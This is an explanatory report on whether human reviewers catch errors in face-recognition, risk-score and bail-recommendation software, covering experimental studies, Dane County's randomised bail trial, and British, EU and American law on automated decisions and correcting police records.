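Australia's passport office uses face-matching software to find people who apply for a second passport under a false name. The software searches more than a million passport photographs and returns the most similar faces, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people make this decision. They took real application photographs, used the software to find eight similar faces for each, and put an older picture of the applicant into half the lists. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

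| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Somebody who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching any fraudsters. The officers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and the more experienced ones did no better than the others.

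The task was hard partly because many photographs of the same person were taken years apart. But ageing cannot explain why participants also did badly on the lists that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that software searching a huge database finds strangers who look more alike than any a human would pick out. The same applies to a police search of tens of millions of photographs.

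The examiners missed as many true matches as everyone else, but they chose the wrong person much less often. In a police search, choosing the wrong person can lead to a wrongful arrest. The study included only seven examiners, however, and cannot show whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural talent made them better.

Passport officers also made mistakes on a simpler task, comparing a photograph with the person standing in front of them. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), they accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

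### How a displayed answer changes a judgement

The passport study measured how well people judge faces without being told the answer. In practice, reviewers often see the software's conclusion first. This can lead to automation bias, where reviewers accept wrong results or fail to look for anything the software did not flag.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers in Maryland whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so half the labels were wrong.

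| Label | Strangers wrongly judged to be the same person | True matches correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Using signal detection theory, Howard and colleagues found that a "same person" label lowered volunteers' threshold, meaning they needed less similarity before calling two faces a match. Their sensitivity, or how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, was about the same with either label. If the label shifts the threshold rather than making people look less carefully, telling reviewers to pay more attention will not do much to stop the bias.

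The effect was moderate. Volunteers still rejected three-quarters of the false matches labelled "same person". They also had no time limit, caseload or colleagues to worry about. In an earlier experiment, Fysh and Bindemann (2018, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*) also found that labels swayed people who had been told to ignore them.

The most recent of these experiments gave people a much better system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants answered each pair, saw a simulated system's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers set the system to be wrong on six pairs and truthfully told participants that it was right 92.3% of the time.

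With the system's help, people's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. Over the whole experiment, they switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. But they would have scored 92.3% by copying the system every time, so they must have rejected many of its correct answers.

A reviewer meant to catch errors matters most when the system is wrong, but on the six pairs it got wrong, people were less accurate after seeing its answer than before. Their accuracy on those pairs fell by 31% when they had ten seconds to look and by about 45% when they had two or five, though with so few errors the difference between these figures could be chance. A system can therefore make people more accurate overall but worse at correcting its mistakes.

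People were more willing to follow the system when they were in doubt. When the system was wrong about a pair of faces, participants changed their answer to match it in 33% of cases where they had been guessing and 6.7% of cases where they had felt certain. The experiment was harsher than most real reviews because participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer. They were also members of the public, not professionals.

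*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) explains that for a person and a system together to outperform either alone, the person must correct the system when it is wrong and defer to it when the person is wrong. This is difficult because the reviewer does not know which of the two is wrong, and people often misjudge the same pairs of faces that the software gets wrong.

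### Judges who depart from risk scores

A face match is either correct or incorrect, at least in principle. But a reviewer may disagree with a risk score either because the forecast looks wrong or because other things matter too.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring the risk of people convicted of nonviolent felonies to help judges keep more low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation against incarceration, who posed almost the same risk. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they kept fewer than half of the people it covered out of jail and prison, and they appeared to use the scores less over time.

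Judges departed from the scores most systematically for young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to score high, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points. The judges were weighing blame, which the forecast left out, rather than correcting a faulty forecast. This helps to explain why the scores did not measurably reduce reoffending.

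The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), estimates that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges reviewed the scores well therefore depends on the standard used, since leniency toward a 19-year-old may have been a good sentencing decision even if it was a poor prediction of reoffending.

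In the courts where scores seemed to have the most influence, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

The only formal effect of Virginia's separate score for sex offenders was to permit longer sentences for people with high scores, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that low scores may have given judges political cover to be lenient, because a judge could put some of the blame on the score if the offender committed another crime.

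### A randomised trial of bail scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide soon after an arrest whether someone must deposit cash to be released or can sign a promise to return, called a signature bond. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

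In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the commissioner only if the case number was even. Only one clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors could not steer cases into either group. Because the two groups were alike, any systematic difference in decisions came from seeing the scores.

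The first 1,891 cases show how often commissioners disagreed with the recommendation. The percentages in the table come from the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

| Recommendation and decision | Commissioner did not see it | Commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 57% of 344 cases | 48% of 335 cases |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 15% of 599 cases | 11% of 613 cases |

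Commissioners who saw the tool's recommendation followed it more often, but they still overrode almost half of its recommendations for cash bail. Some decisions shifted towards cash and others away from it, so commissioners required cash in about a quarter of cases whether or not they saw the recommendation. A hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin shows how the tool could tip a decision. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official deciding bail called it "a close call" and followed the tool, which recommended release without payment. Participants in the face-matching experiment also relied on the system most when they were unsure.

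Researchers can't easily tell which overrides were right. If a commissioner requires cash from somebody who then commits no crime, nobody knows whether that person would have behaved as well on a signature bond. The trial avoids this problem by comparing the groups. As an invented example, suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. If commissioners give signature bonds to 600 of these people in one group and 620 in the other, the second group has 20 fewer needless demands for cash, whatever the unknown number is.

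In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used this method and found that seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often commissioners were wrong. They also estimated that if the county had followed every recommendation automatically, substantially more people who would have committed no new crime would have had to pay cash. The commissioners who overrode harsh recommendations therefore protected some people from a wrong score.

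This result supports human decisions more than it supports human review of software. Commissioners did about as well when they never saw the tool's output. Unlike the tool, they had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. Their advantage may have come from this information rather than from skill at spotting bad scores.

Which system is better also depends on how one weighs the errors. On these data, commissioners alone were better than the tool alone if a needless demand for cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit a crime. At lower weights, the data were inconclusive.

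Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model, to make bail decisions from the tool's inputs. Like the tool, it would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the commissioners did. But Llama 3 is far behind current models and did not have the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so the result does not show how a newer model would do with the full file.

The 2025 analysis used only about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) had already reported results for the whole trial. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when commissioners saw the score and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the group with scores committed a new crime while awaiting the outcome of their case, compared with 27% in the group without.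 That difference was not significant, nor were the changes in missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The tool was poor at telling high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and bail seemed to make little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to deposit cash. If that estimate is right, even perfect reviewers could not have reduced crime much by choosing between signature bonds and cash bail.

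### What an imperfect check does to 100,000 flags

Suppose a system flags 100,000 records, each of which would count against someone, and 2,000 of the flags are wrong. Reviewers remove 60% of the wrong flags, or 1,200, and leave 800 in place. They also mistakenly reject 1% of the 98,000 correct flags, or 980.

| Share of wrong flags caught | Wrong flags that stand | Correct flags lost | Total errors after review |
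|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 980 | 2,580 |
| 60% | 800 | 980 | 1,780 |
| 90% | 200 | 980 | 1,180 |

At a catch rate of 60%, the review barely reduces the total number of errors, and below 49% it increases them. It can still be worthwhile, depending on the harm each kind of error does. If a wrong flag gives an innocent person a criminal record and losing a correct flag lets somebody off a small fine, removing 1,200 wrong flags is well worth losing 980 correct ones. If losing a correct flag lets a dangerous person work in a care home, the trade may not be worthwhile.

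Reviewers who catch most false matches can also reject many correct ones. The volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment rejected 75% of false matches labelled "same person", but they also failed to confirm 28% of the true ones. At those rates, reviewers of the 100,000 flags would miss 500 wrong ones and lose 27,440 correct ones. The experiment deliberately used difficult pairs, so real reviewers should lose fewer. Still, a catch rate means little without the share of correct results that reviewers reject.

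Human review is more useful when the software is often wrong. If half of the 100,000 flags were wrong, the same reviewers would remove 30,000 wrong flags and only 500 correct ones. Queensland's camera reviewers were in a similar position, because few of the software's flags ended in a fine.

As software improves, there are fewer errors left to catch, and each one takes longer to find. Checking all 100,000 flags at two minutes each takes about 3,300 hours. If 2,000 flags are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of them, reviewers spend nearly three hours for each wrong flag they remove. Rare errors are also easier to miss. White and colleagues put a match in half of their lists, but they cite a report that only about one passport application in 400 was fraudulent. They also cite laboratory work in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when mismatches were uncommon. They conclude that officers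 may do substantially worse at work than in the experiment.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty prohibited or restricted fully automated decisions. Green found that the policies rarely cited evidence that human oversight works, and that those that discussed the evidence usually expressed doubts.

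Green argues that policies requiring human oversight make bad algorithms look acceptable without removing their danger, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require. An agency can adopt a tool that it would never trust to work alone, because a person will be watching. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may be a junior employee with little power over how the system works.

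Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would publish a written explanation of why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that reviewers can do what it expects of them and that the tool improves their decisions. It could use the system only after public review and approval. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy. Green does not want to ban algorithms or let them decide alone.

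One reply is that imperfect reviewers still prevent a great deal of harm. Without them, Queensland would have sent many more fines, and Dane County would have required cash from more people who posed no danger. Green's approach fits both examples. Queensland could show that its reviewers remove most of the bad flags. Dane County's tool would have failed Green's test because it did not improve the commissioners' decisions. The county could have dropped the tool and kept the commissioners.

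A stronger reply is that an agency can approve a system only on its average performance. Public review in advance would not have revealed that Angela Lipps was in Tennessee, because somebody had to look at her bank records to find that out. This is a reason to have both public review of systems and human review of individual cases, and to give the people reviewing cases the power to look beyond the software's output.

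Institutional oversight also has practical problems. The Dane County trial began in 2017 and its final results came out in January 2024. A police force might replace its software several times in that period, and small forces could not afford such a trial for every tool. Public approval is not a complete protection either, since most voters will never be harmed by a gang database and may approve one. Agencies could test reviewers' accuracy without waiting years to see who reoffends, but this would not show whether the system does any good.

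### Designs for better review

The evidence is strongest for choosing reviewers by ability. In the passport study, performance varied far more between individuals than between experienced officers and students. White and colleagues recommend testing staff on realistic lists and selecting those who do well. Such testing costs little, but it is better suited to face matching, where the testers know the right answers, than to decisions about charging or barring, where people may disagree about the right answer.

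Another approach is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment did this and still gave up correct answers. The experiment had no group that saw the system's answer from the start, so it cannot show whether judging first reduced the bias. It may be better to keep the two judgements separate and have a third party or a formula combine them. Hua and colleagues cite research in which this was more accurate than either the person or the system alone. It also leaves a record of the reviewer's judgement before the software could influence it.

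No comparable experiment has tested requiring independent evidence, such as bank records, but the wrongful arrests support it because the officers and witnesses who compared faces did not correct the mistake. Howard and colleagues suggest this may be because the same facial features mislead both people and algorithms.

A second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. Suppose each independently catches 60% of the 2,000 wrong flags, and either can reject a flag. Then 320 wrong flags will stand, although the number of correct flags lost will rise from 980 to about 1,950. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, 800 wrong flags will stand, the same as with one reviewer. Real results will usually fall between the two, because reviewers find the same cases difficult. Howard and colleagues' volunteers followed a label from a human as readily as one from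 a computer, even though more of them distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's, so the second reviewer should not know what the first decided.

Some evidence supports limiting caseloads. Fysh and Bindemann cite experiments in which people became worse at spotting mismatched faces during a long session and when they were short of time. But extra time does not eliminate errors. Hua and colleagues' participants reached 79.8% accuracy with the system's help when they had ten seconds, and 77.6% when they had two. White and colleagues also tested 36 students with no time limit, who got fewer than half of the lists right. Limiting caseloads is probably more useful for reviewing long files, such as those DBS caseworkers read, than for comparing faces.

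An agency can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors among the real cases. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that officers check at work, though they did not test this. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be from 46% to 74%. Narrowing this to 5 points either way would take about 370 planted errors. The agency would also need to plant correct results to see how many the reviewer rejects, and to remove every test case before it affected anyone. Giving reviewers feedback on the planted errors could also improve their work, since White and colleagues cite studies in which feedback made people more accurate at matching faces.

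Agencies should also record every case in which a reviewer disagrees with the software, and the reason. If reviewers almost never disagree, they may not be checking. But frequent disagreement doesn't prove that the review is good. Dane County's commissioners went against the tool in about a quarter of the cases where they saw its recommendation, and seeing it made them no more accurate. The record becomes useful when the agency compares it with what happened later, such as whether an appeal succeeded or an alibi emerged. The record may also help in court. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London councils, describes an Austrian case in which the court had to decide whether a process was solely automated. The factors that counted against finding that it was included record keeping, routine human scrutiny and training staff to make their own assessments.

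## Legal rights to a human decision and to correction

In Britain and the European Union, a person's rights depend partly on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision about them. If not, they can usually ask for a human to look at the case. The special rules on automated decisions do not apply when an official was meaningfully involved, however heavily that official relied on software. As Shoosmiths explains, human review therefore helps determine whether a decision was solely automated, and the law may also require it afterwards. American law has no general rule of this kind.

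### Police data in Britain

Most British employers follow the UK GDPR, the general data protection law. Police forces and prosecutors follow a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 when they handle personal data for law enforcement. Since 5 February 2026, sections 50A to 50D of that Act have governed their automated decisions.

Under section 50A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The section does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict characteristics such as a person's behaviour or reliability. A decision is "significant" if it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect. A criminal charge clearly qualifies. Exclusion from a diversion programme such as Checkpoint probably does too, because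 it exposes the suspect to prosecution. A flag that only prompts an officer to open a file probably does not qualify.

When the police use software alone to make a significant decision, they must normally tell the person about it and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Ministers can add to these safeguards by regulation, with Parliament's approval. They can also specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

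The original *Data Protection Act 2018* set stricter limits on when the police could automate a decision and specified more precisely what had to happen next.

| | Old sections 49 and 50 | Sections 50A to 50D |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated significant decisions | Forbidden unless the law required or authorised them | Allowed, with safeguards |
| The same decisions using sensitive data | No separate rule in these sections | Forbidden without explicit consent, unless the law requires or authorises them |
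| Notice | In writing, as soon as reasonably practicable | Information about the decision, with no set form or deadline |
| Human review | The person had a month to ask for it, and the force had a month to respond | On request, with no set deadline |
| Exemption to protect investigations | None in these sections | Yes, if a person reconsiders the decision afterwards |

Sensitive data include biometric data used to identify someone, so restrictions close to the old ban still apply to face matches. A risk score built from arrests, age and postcode may not involve sensitive data. The change therefore loosens the rules for police more for tools like HART than for facial recognition.

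The exemption in section 50C covers cases where the safeguards would, for example, obstruct an inquiry or prejudice the detection of a crime. Suppose software adds a man to a list of people wanted for arrest. Telling him would give him a chance to flee, so the force could withhold all the safeguards, but it would have to reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. The exemption does not lift the separate restriction on sensitive data.

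Because this arrangement provides a review without a request, it could reach many more people than the old rule, which helped only those who asked. Most defendants in the single justice procedure do not even reply to the charge. But the man on the list would not know about the review, so he could not tell the reviewer that he had an alibi. The officers might also arrest him before the review, since the Act sets no fixed deadline.

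The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, set up a commission whose report, Veale (2019), *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System*, recommended that the Act specify what kind of human input stops a decision from being solely automated. The new wording only partly does this, because it replaces one undefined phrase with another. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which introduced this wording, sets a looser test for the intelligence services. The rules don't apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", which an official with an approve button has even if he never reads the file.

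### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces these rules. Its June 2026 update to *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* says that the police can now make significant automated decisions in more circumstances. However, its detailed police guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still describes the old law and is marked as under review. The guidance says that a "token review" is not enough. The reviewer must analyse the decision carefully, consider all the available input and output data, and have the authority and competence to change the result. The guidance also describes harmful decisions by software alone as rare in law enforcement, but this is reassuring only if officers properly review the software's results before approving them.

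The ICO's newest explanation of meaningful involvement is a March 2026 draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* It covers employers and other organisations under the general law, while the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) directs the police to their own guide. But the two laws use the same phrase, so the draft helps show how the ICO might read the police rules.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, reviewers should understand the system's limits, consider the data behind the decision and be able to change the decision before it takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the unchecked decisions without human involvement. A personnel manager who reviews the clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness meets the standard. Many employers seem to fall short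 of it. The ICO found that firms often described recruitment software as supporting a decision when in practice it was making one, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*.

The ICO also warned in 2019 that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. An organisation therefore needs records of how its staff reach decisions, as well as a policy requiring them to assess the system's output for themselves.

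Audits suggest that some police forces would struggle to produce such records. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, covers audits of five forces that led to 107 recommendations. Compliance was generally worse for searches of stored photographs than for live cameras, and the urgent problems included oversight, training and checks on accuracy. In November 2026, the Home Office confirmed that the government plans a new statutory framework and an independent oversight body. According to Biometric Update, the Police Reform Bill that is to contain them had not yet reached Parliament that month.

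### The European rules

*Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, governs police data in the EU. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Britain has dropped this default prohibition.

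These decisions may use sensitive data only with suitable safeguards. Article 11 also bans profiling that results in discrimination based on such data. Veale's report criticised Britain for leaving that ban out of the 2018 Act. Sections 50A to 50D do not contain it either, although British equality law still applies.

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems as well as the decisions. It classes many police and recruitment tools as high-risk, including remote face identification, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, and software that filters job applications. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public authorities must also assess a system's effect on fundamental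 rights before using it, as the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains.

Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule, which requires at least two qualified people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Police need not follow this rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, according to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a guide to the Act's obligations. A country could therefore exempt the searches most likely to end in an arrest. Article 26 also forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of a retrospective face search, and this ban has no such exception.

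None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that systems already on the market by then can benefit from a grace period, and that the amendment also clarified its scope. The Act as originally adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

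Since February 2025, it has been illegal to use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. It would probably not cover a tool like HART, because the people HART scored were already under arrest on suspicion of a particular offence and an officer decided whether to charge them. Such a tool would instead be a high-risk system.

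### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The German court handling the case had found that lenders almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores.

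The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the lender made its decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, could say that it had decided nothing.

The reasoning fits some background checks well. If a screening company marks an applicant as failing an employer's criteria and the employer almost always follows that result, the company may have made the decision. Its application to police work is less certain, because the court was interpreting the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive has very similar wording, which is a good reason to read the two the same way. But a police force often runs the software and makes the decision itself, so it cannot claim that somebody else holds the missing information.

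The gap can reappear when one agency runs the search and another investigates, as in Robert Dillon's case. If that happened in the EU, and the detective relied strongly on the other agency's score, a court could apply the SCHUFA reasoning and treat that score as the decision. That would be harder if the detective had independently checked Dillon's movements.

British courts can consider the judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU. They may reach a similar result under section 50A, which treats heavy reliance on profiling as a factor in deciding whether human involvement was meaningful.

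### The American position

No federal law gives people a general right to have a human make or review a decision about them, but the Constitution provides more limited protections. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware*, a defendant can challenge a warrant that an officer obtained with a deliberate or reckless falsehood. Many lower courts apply the same principle to important facts that the officer left out. Mere carelessness with a face match may not meet that standard.

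The Constitution also requires "due process", or fair procedures, before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing if they received warnings about its limitations and did not treat it as the deciding factor. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed people accused of fraud through Michigan's MiDAS system to pursue due process claims against state officials.

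Damage to someone's reputation is harder to challenge. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had circulated a leaflet of "active shoplifters" that included a man who had been arrested but never convicted. His supervisor saw it and warned him, though he kept his job. The Supreme Court ruled that harm to reputation alone did not entitle him to due process. A person who loses a private job because of a misleading arrest record may therefore have no constitutional claim over the record.

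Some states have gone further for particular tools. Since July 2021, Washington State has required "meaningful human review" when public agencies use facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects. Reviewers must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. Under the same law, a match alone cannot establish probable cause. Maryland has required additional, independently obtained evidence since October 2024, and Indiana and Detroit have the line-up rules described earlier.

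Utah and California let police write reports with generative AI but regulate its use. Utah has required a disclaimer on these reports since May 2025, and the officer must certify that they have checked the report for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also makes police keep the AI's first draft and a record of the audio or video it was based on, so a defence lawyer can look for sentences that the software invented and the officer failed to remove.

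### An officer who approves a match in seconds

Suppose a search of custody photographs returns a man as a possible match for a burglar. An officer presses "confirm" after four seconds, and colleagues arrest the man that evening because of the match.

In Britain, the officer's review would probably fail the ICO's test, because four seconds is too short to consider the quality of the original picture, the other candidates and anything else the police know about the man. If the decision was solely automated, section 50B would forbid it unless he had given explicit consent or the law authorised it. The ordinary power of arrest depends on an officer's reasonable suspicion, so it would be hard to argue that this power authorises software to choose whom to arrest.

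The force could reply that the officer was free to reject the match and that some pictures are clear enough to judge at a glance. If a court agreed, sections 50B and 50C would not apply. The general duties still would. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) lists several, including that facial recognition must be strictly necessary and accurate and that forces must take steps to eliminate bias. The outcome could depend on the system's log, because a record of hundreds of approvals at four seconds each would be strong evidence against the force.

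Under the EU directive, the main issue would also be whether the decision was solely automated. From December 2027, the AI Act would normally require a second person to verify the match separately, unless the police exception applied. If two people each approved the match in four seconds, there would be enough reviewers, but they would hardly have met the duty to verify it.

An American court would give more weight to the other evidence than to how long the officer took. Without other evidence, the arrest would break the rule that Judge Meredith applied in Kentucky. If a witness then picked the man from a line-up, that might satisfy some courts, but it would not satisfy Detroit's rule. In Washington, the man could also argue that four seconds was not a meaningful review.

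### Correcting or deleting a police record

Suppose the man proves he was at work during the burglary. His arrest is still on the Police National Computer. British law gives him a right to have inaccurate police data corrected, but the entry accurately records that the police arrested him on suspicion of burglary. He can ask the force to complete the record by adding that the match was wrong. To have the arrest removed, he has to ask for deletion.

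Someone who wants a police record deleted can start by requesting a copy of their data, which is free and normally takes up to a month, or longer for complex requests. They can then apply, with evidence, to the force that owns the record. Mistaken identity is a ground for deletion under the national rules. They should ask separately about the custody photograph, local files and any copy on the Police National Database.

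The *Data Protection Act 2018* gives him a separate right to erasure if keeping the data would breach its principles, for instance because the data are excessive or no longer needed. If the police need the data as evidence, they can restrict how the data are used instead of erasing them. A force that refuses must normally give its reasons. He can complain to the force and then to the ICO. Under the rules described in the ICO's 2026 update, the force must acknowledge his complaint within 30 days. He can also ask a court to order the force to comply.

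Article 7 of the directive requires police who have sent out incorrect data to notify the recipients without delay, and British law has a similar duty. If an error has already appeared on a DBS certificate, the applicant should also dispute the certificate, because an employer may decide before the force finishes its review. If the record belongs to somebody else, the DBS may use the applicant's fingerprints to prove it.

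Someone in the United States can ask the FBI for their record and challenge an error. The FBI usually passes the challenge to the agency that supplied the entry, so going to that agency or the state repository first is often quicker. Whether a person can remove an accurate record of a mistaken arrest depends on state law. In California, a person can seek a finding of "factual innocence", after which the arrest record is sealed and eventually destroyed. Commercial copies have to be disputed separately under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

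### AI companies' usage policies

Major AI companies also restrict automated police and employment decisions through their contracts with customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including law enforcement and employment. They also prohibit using only personal traits or profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 forbids automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk areas, such as employment, without human supervision.

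Anthropic's policy, as of September 2025, bans using its models to make criminal justice determinations, such as parole or sentencing decisions. It treats employment as a high-risk use and requires a qualified person to review the output in consumer-facing products. Since 2024, Microsoft has barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

A company can suspend a customer who breaks these rules, but that does not get the person wrongly charged or rejected a new decision. The company may also be unable to tell whether an officer read a summary before approving it. It has even less control over models that anyone can download, such as the OpenAI model that writes the DBS's summaries. OpenAI's short usage policy for that model mainly requires users to obey the law.

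## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision

In 1978 France barred its courts from judging anyone's conduct on the basis of an automated profile, and later European laws adopted similar limits. But in *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds that no jurisdiction has clearly justified such a right or settled exactly what it involves. Huq examines the possible justifications and concludes that none supports a general right. Some of them are still good reasons to want a person to make particular decisions.

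### Unforeseen cases and mercy

A driver might break a 50 mph limit because the child in the back seat has stopped breathing. A police officer who stops the car can see why and let the driver go, but a speed camera can't.

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, contrasts rules with standards. A rule, such as a 50 mph limit, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires somebody to judge the circumstances afterwards. Citron argues that software can only apply rules and that no rule can anticipate every circumstance, so agencies should not automate policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances.

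Under British public law, officials with discretion must not "fetter" it by following a policy so rigidly that they never consider an exception. Grace (2019), in *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?*, includes fettering among the arguments people could use in court against police algorithms.

Huq replies that new facts are irrelevant under a fixed rule, because the driver broke the limit whatever the reason, and that nobody has a right to mercy. Discretion can also be unfair. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. The differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

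This reply works well for deciding whether the driver was speeding, but less well for deciding what should happen next, because police and prosecutors do not have to punish every offence they can prove. A suspect has no right to a caution instead of a charge, but can reasonably expect somebody to consider it. Huq partly accepts this, since he would not let machines make morally charged judgements. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who generally favours automation, concedes in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that an automated state might be less empathic.

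Citron's claim that software can only apply rules is now dated. A language model can read a driver's letter about an emergency involving a child and recommend cancelling the fine, even if no programmer foresaw that situation. The case for requiring a human decision therefore depends less on whether software can recognise an exception and more on who should have the power to grant one.

### Who answers for the decision

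In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the human rights group Liberty calls for a named person to be accountable for every AI-assisted police decision, and for clear consequences for misuse. The argument is that anyone who uses public power against somebody should have to justify it and face a penalty for abusing it. On this view, a person must make the decision because a program can do neither.

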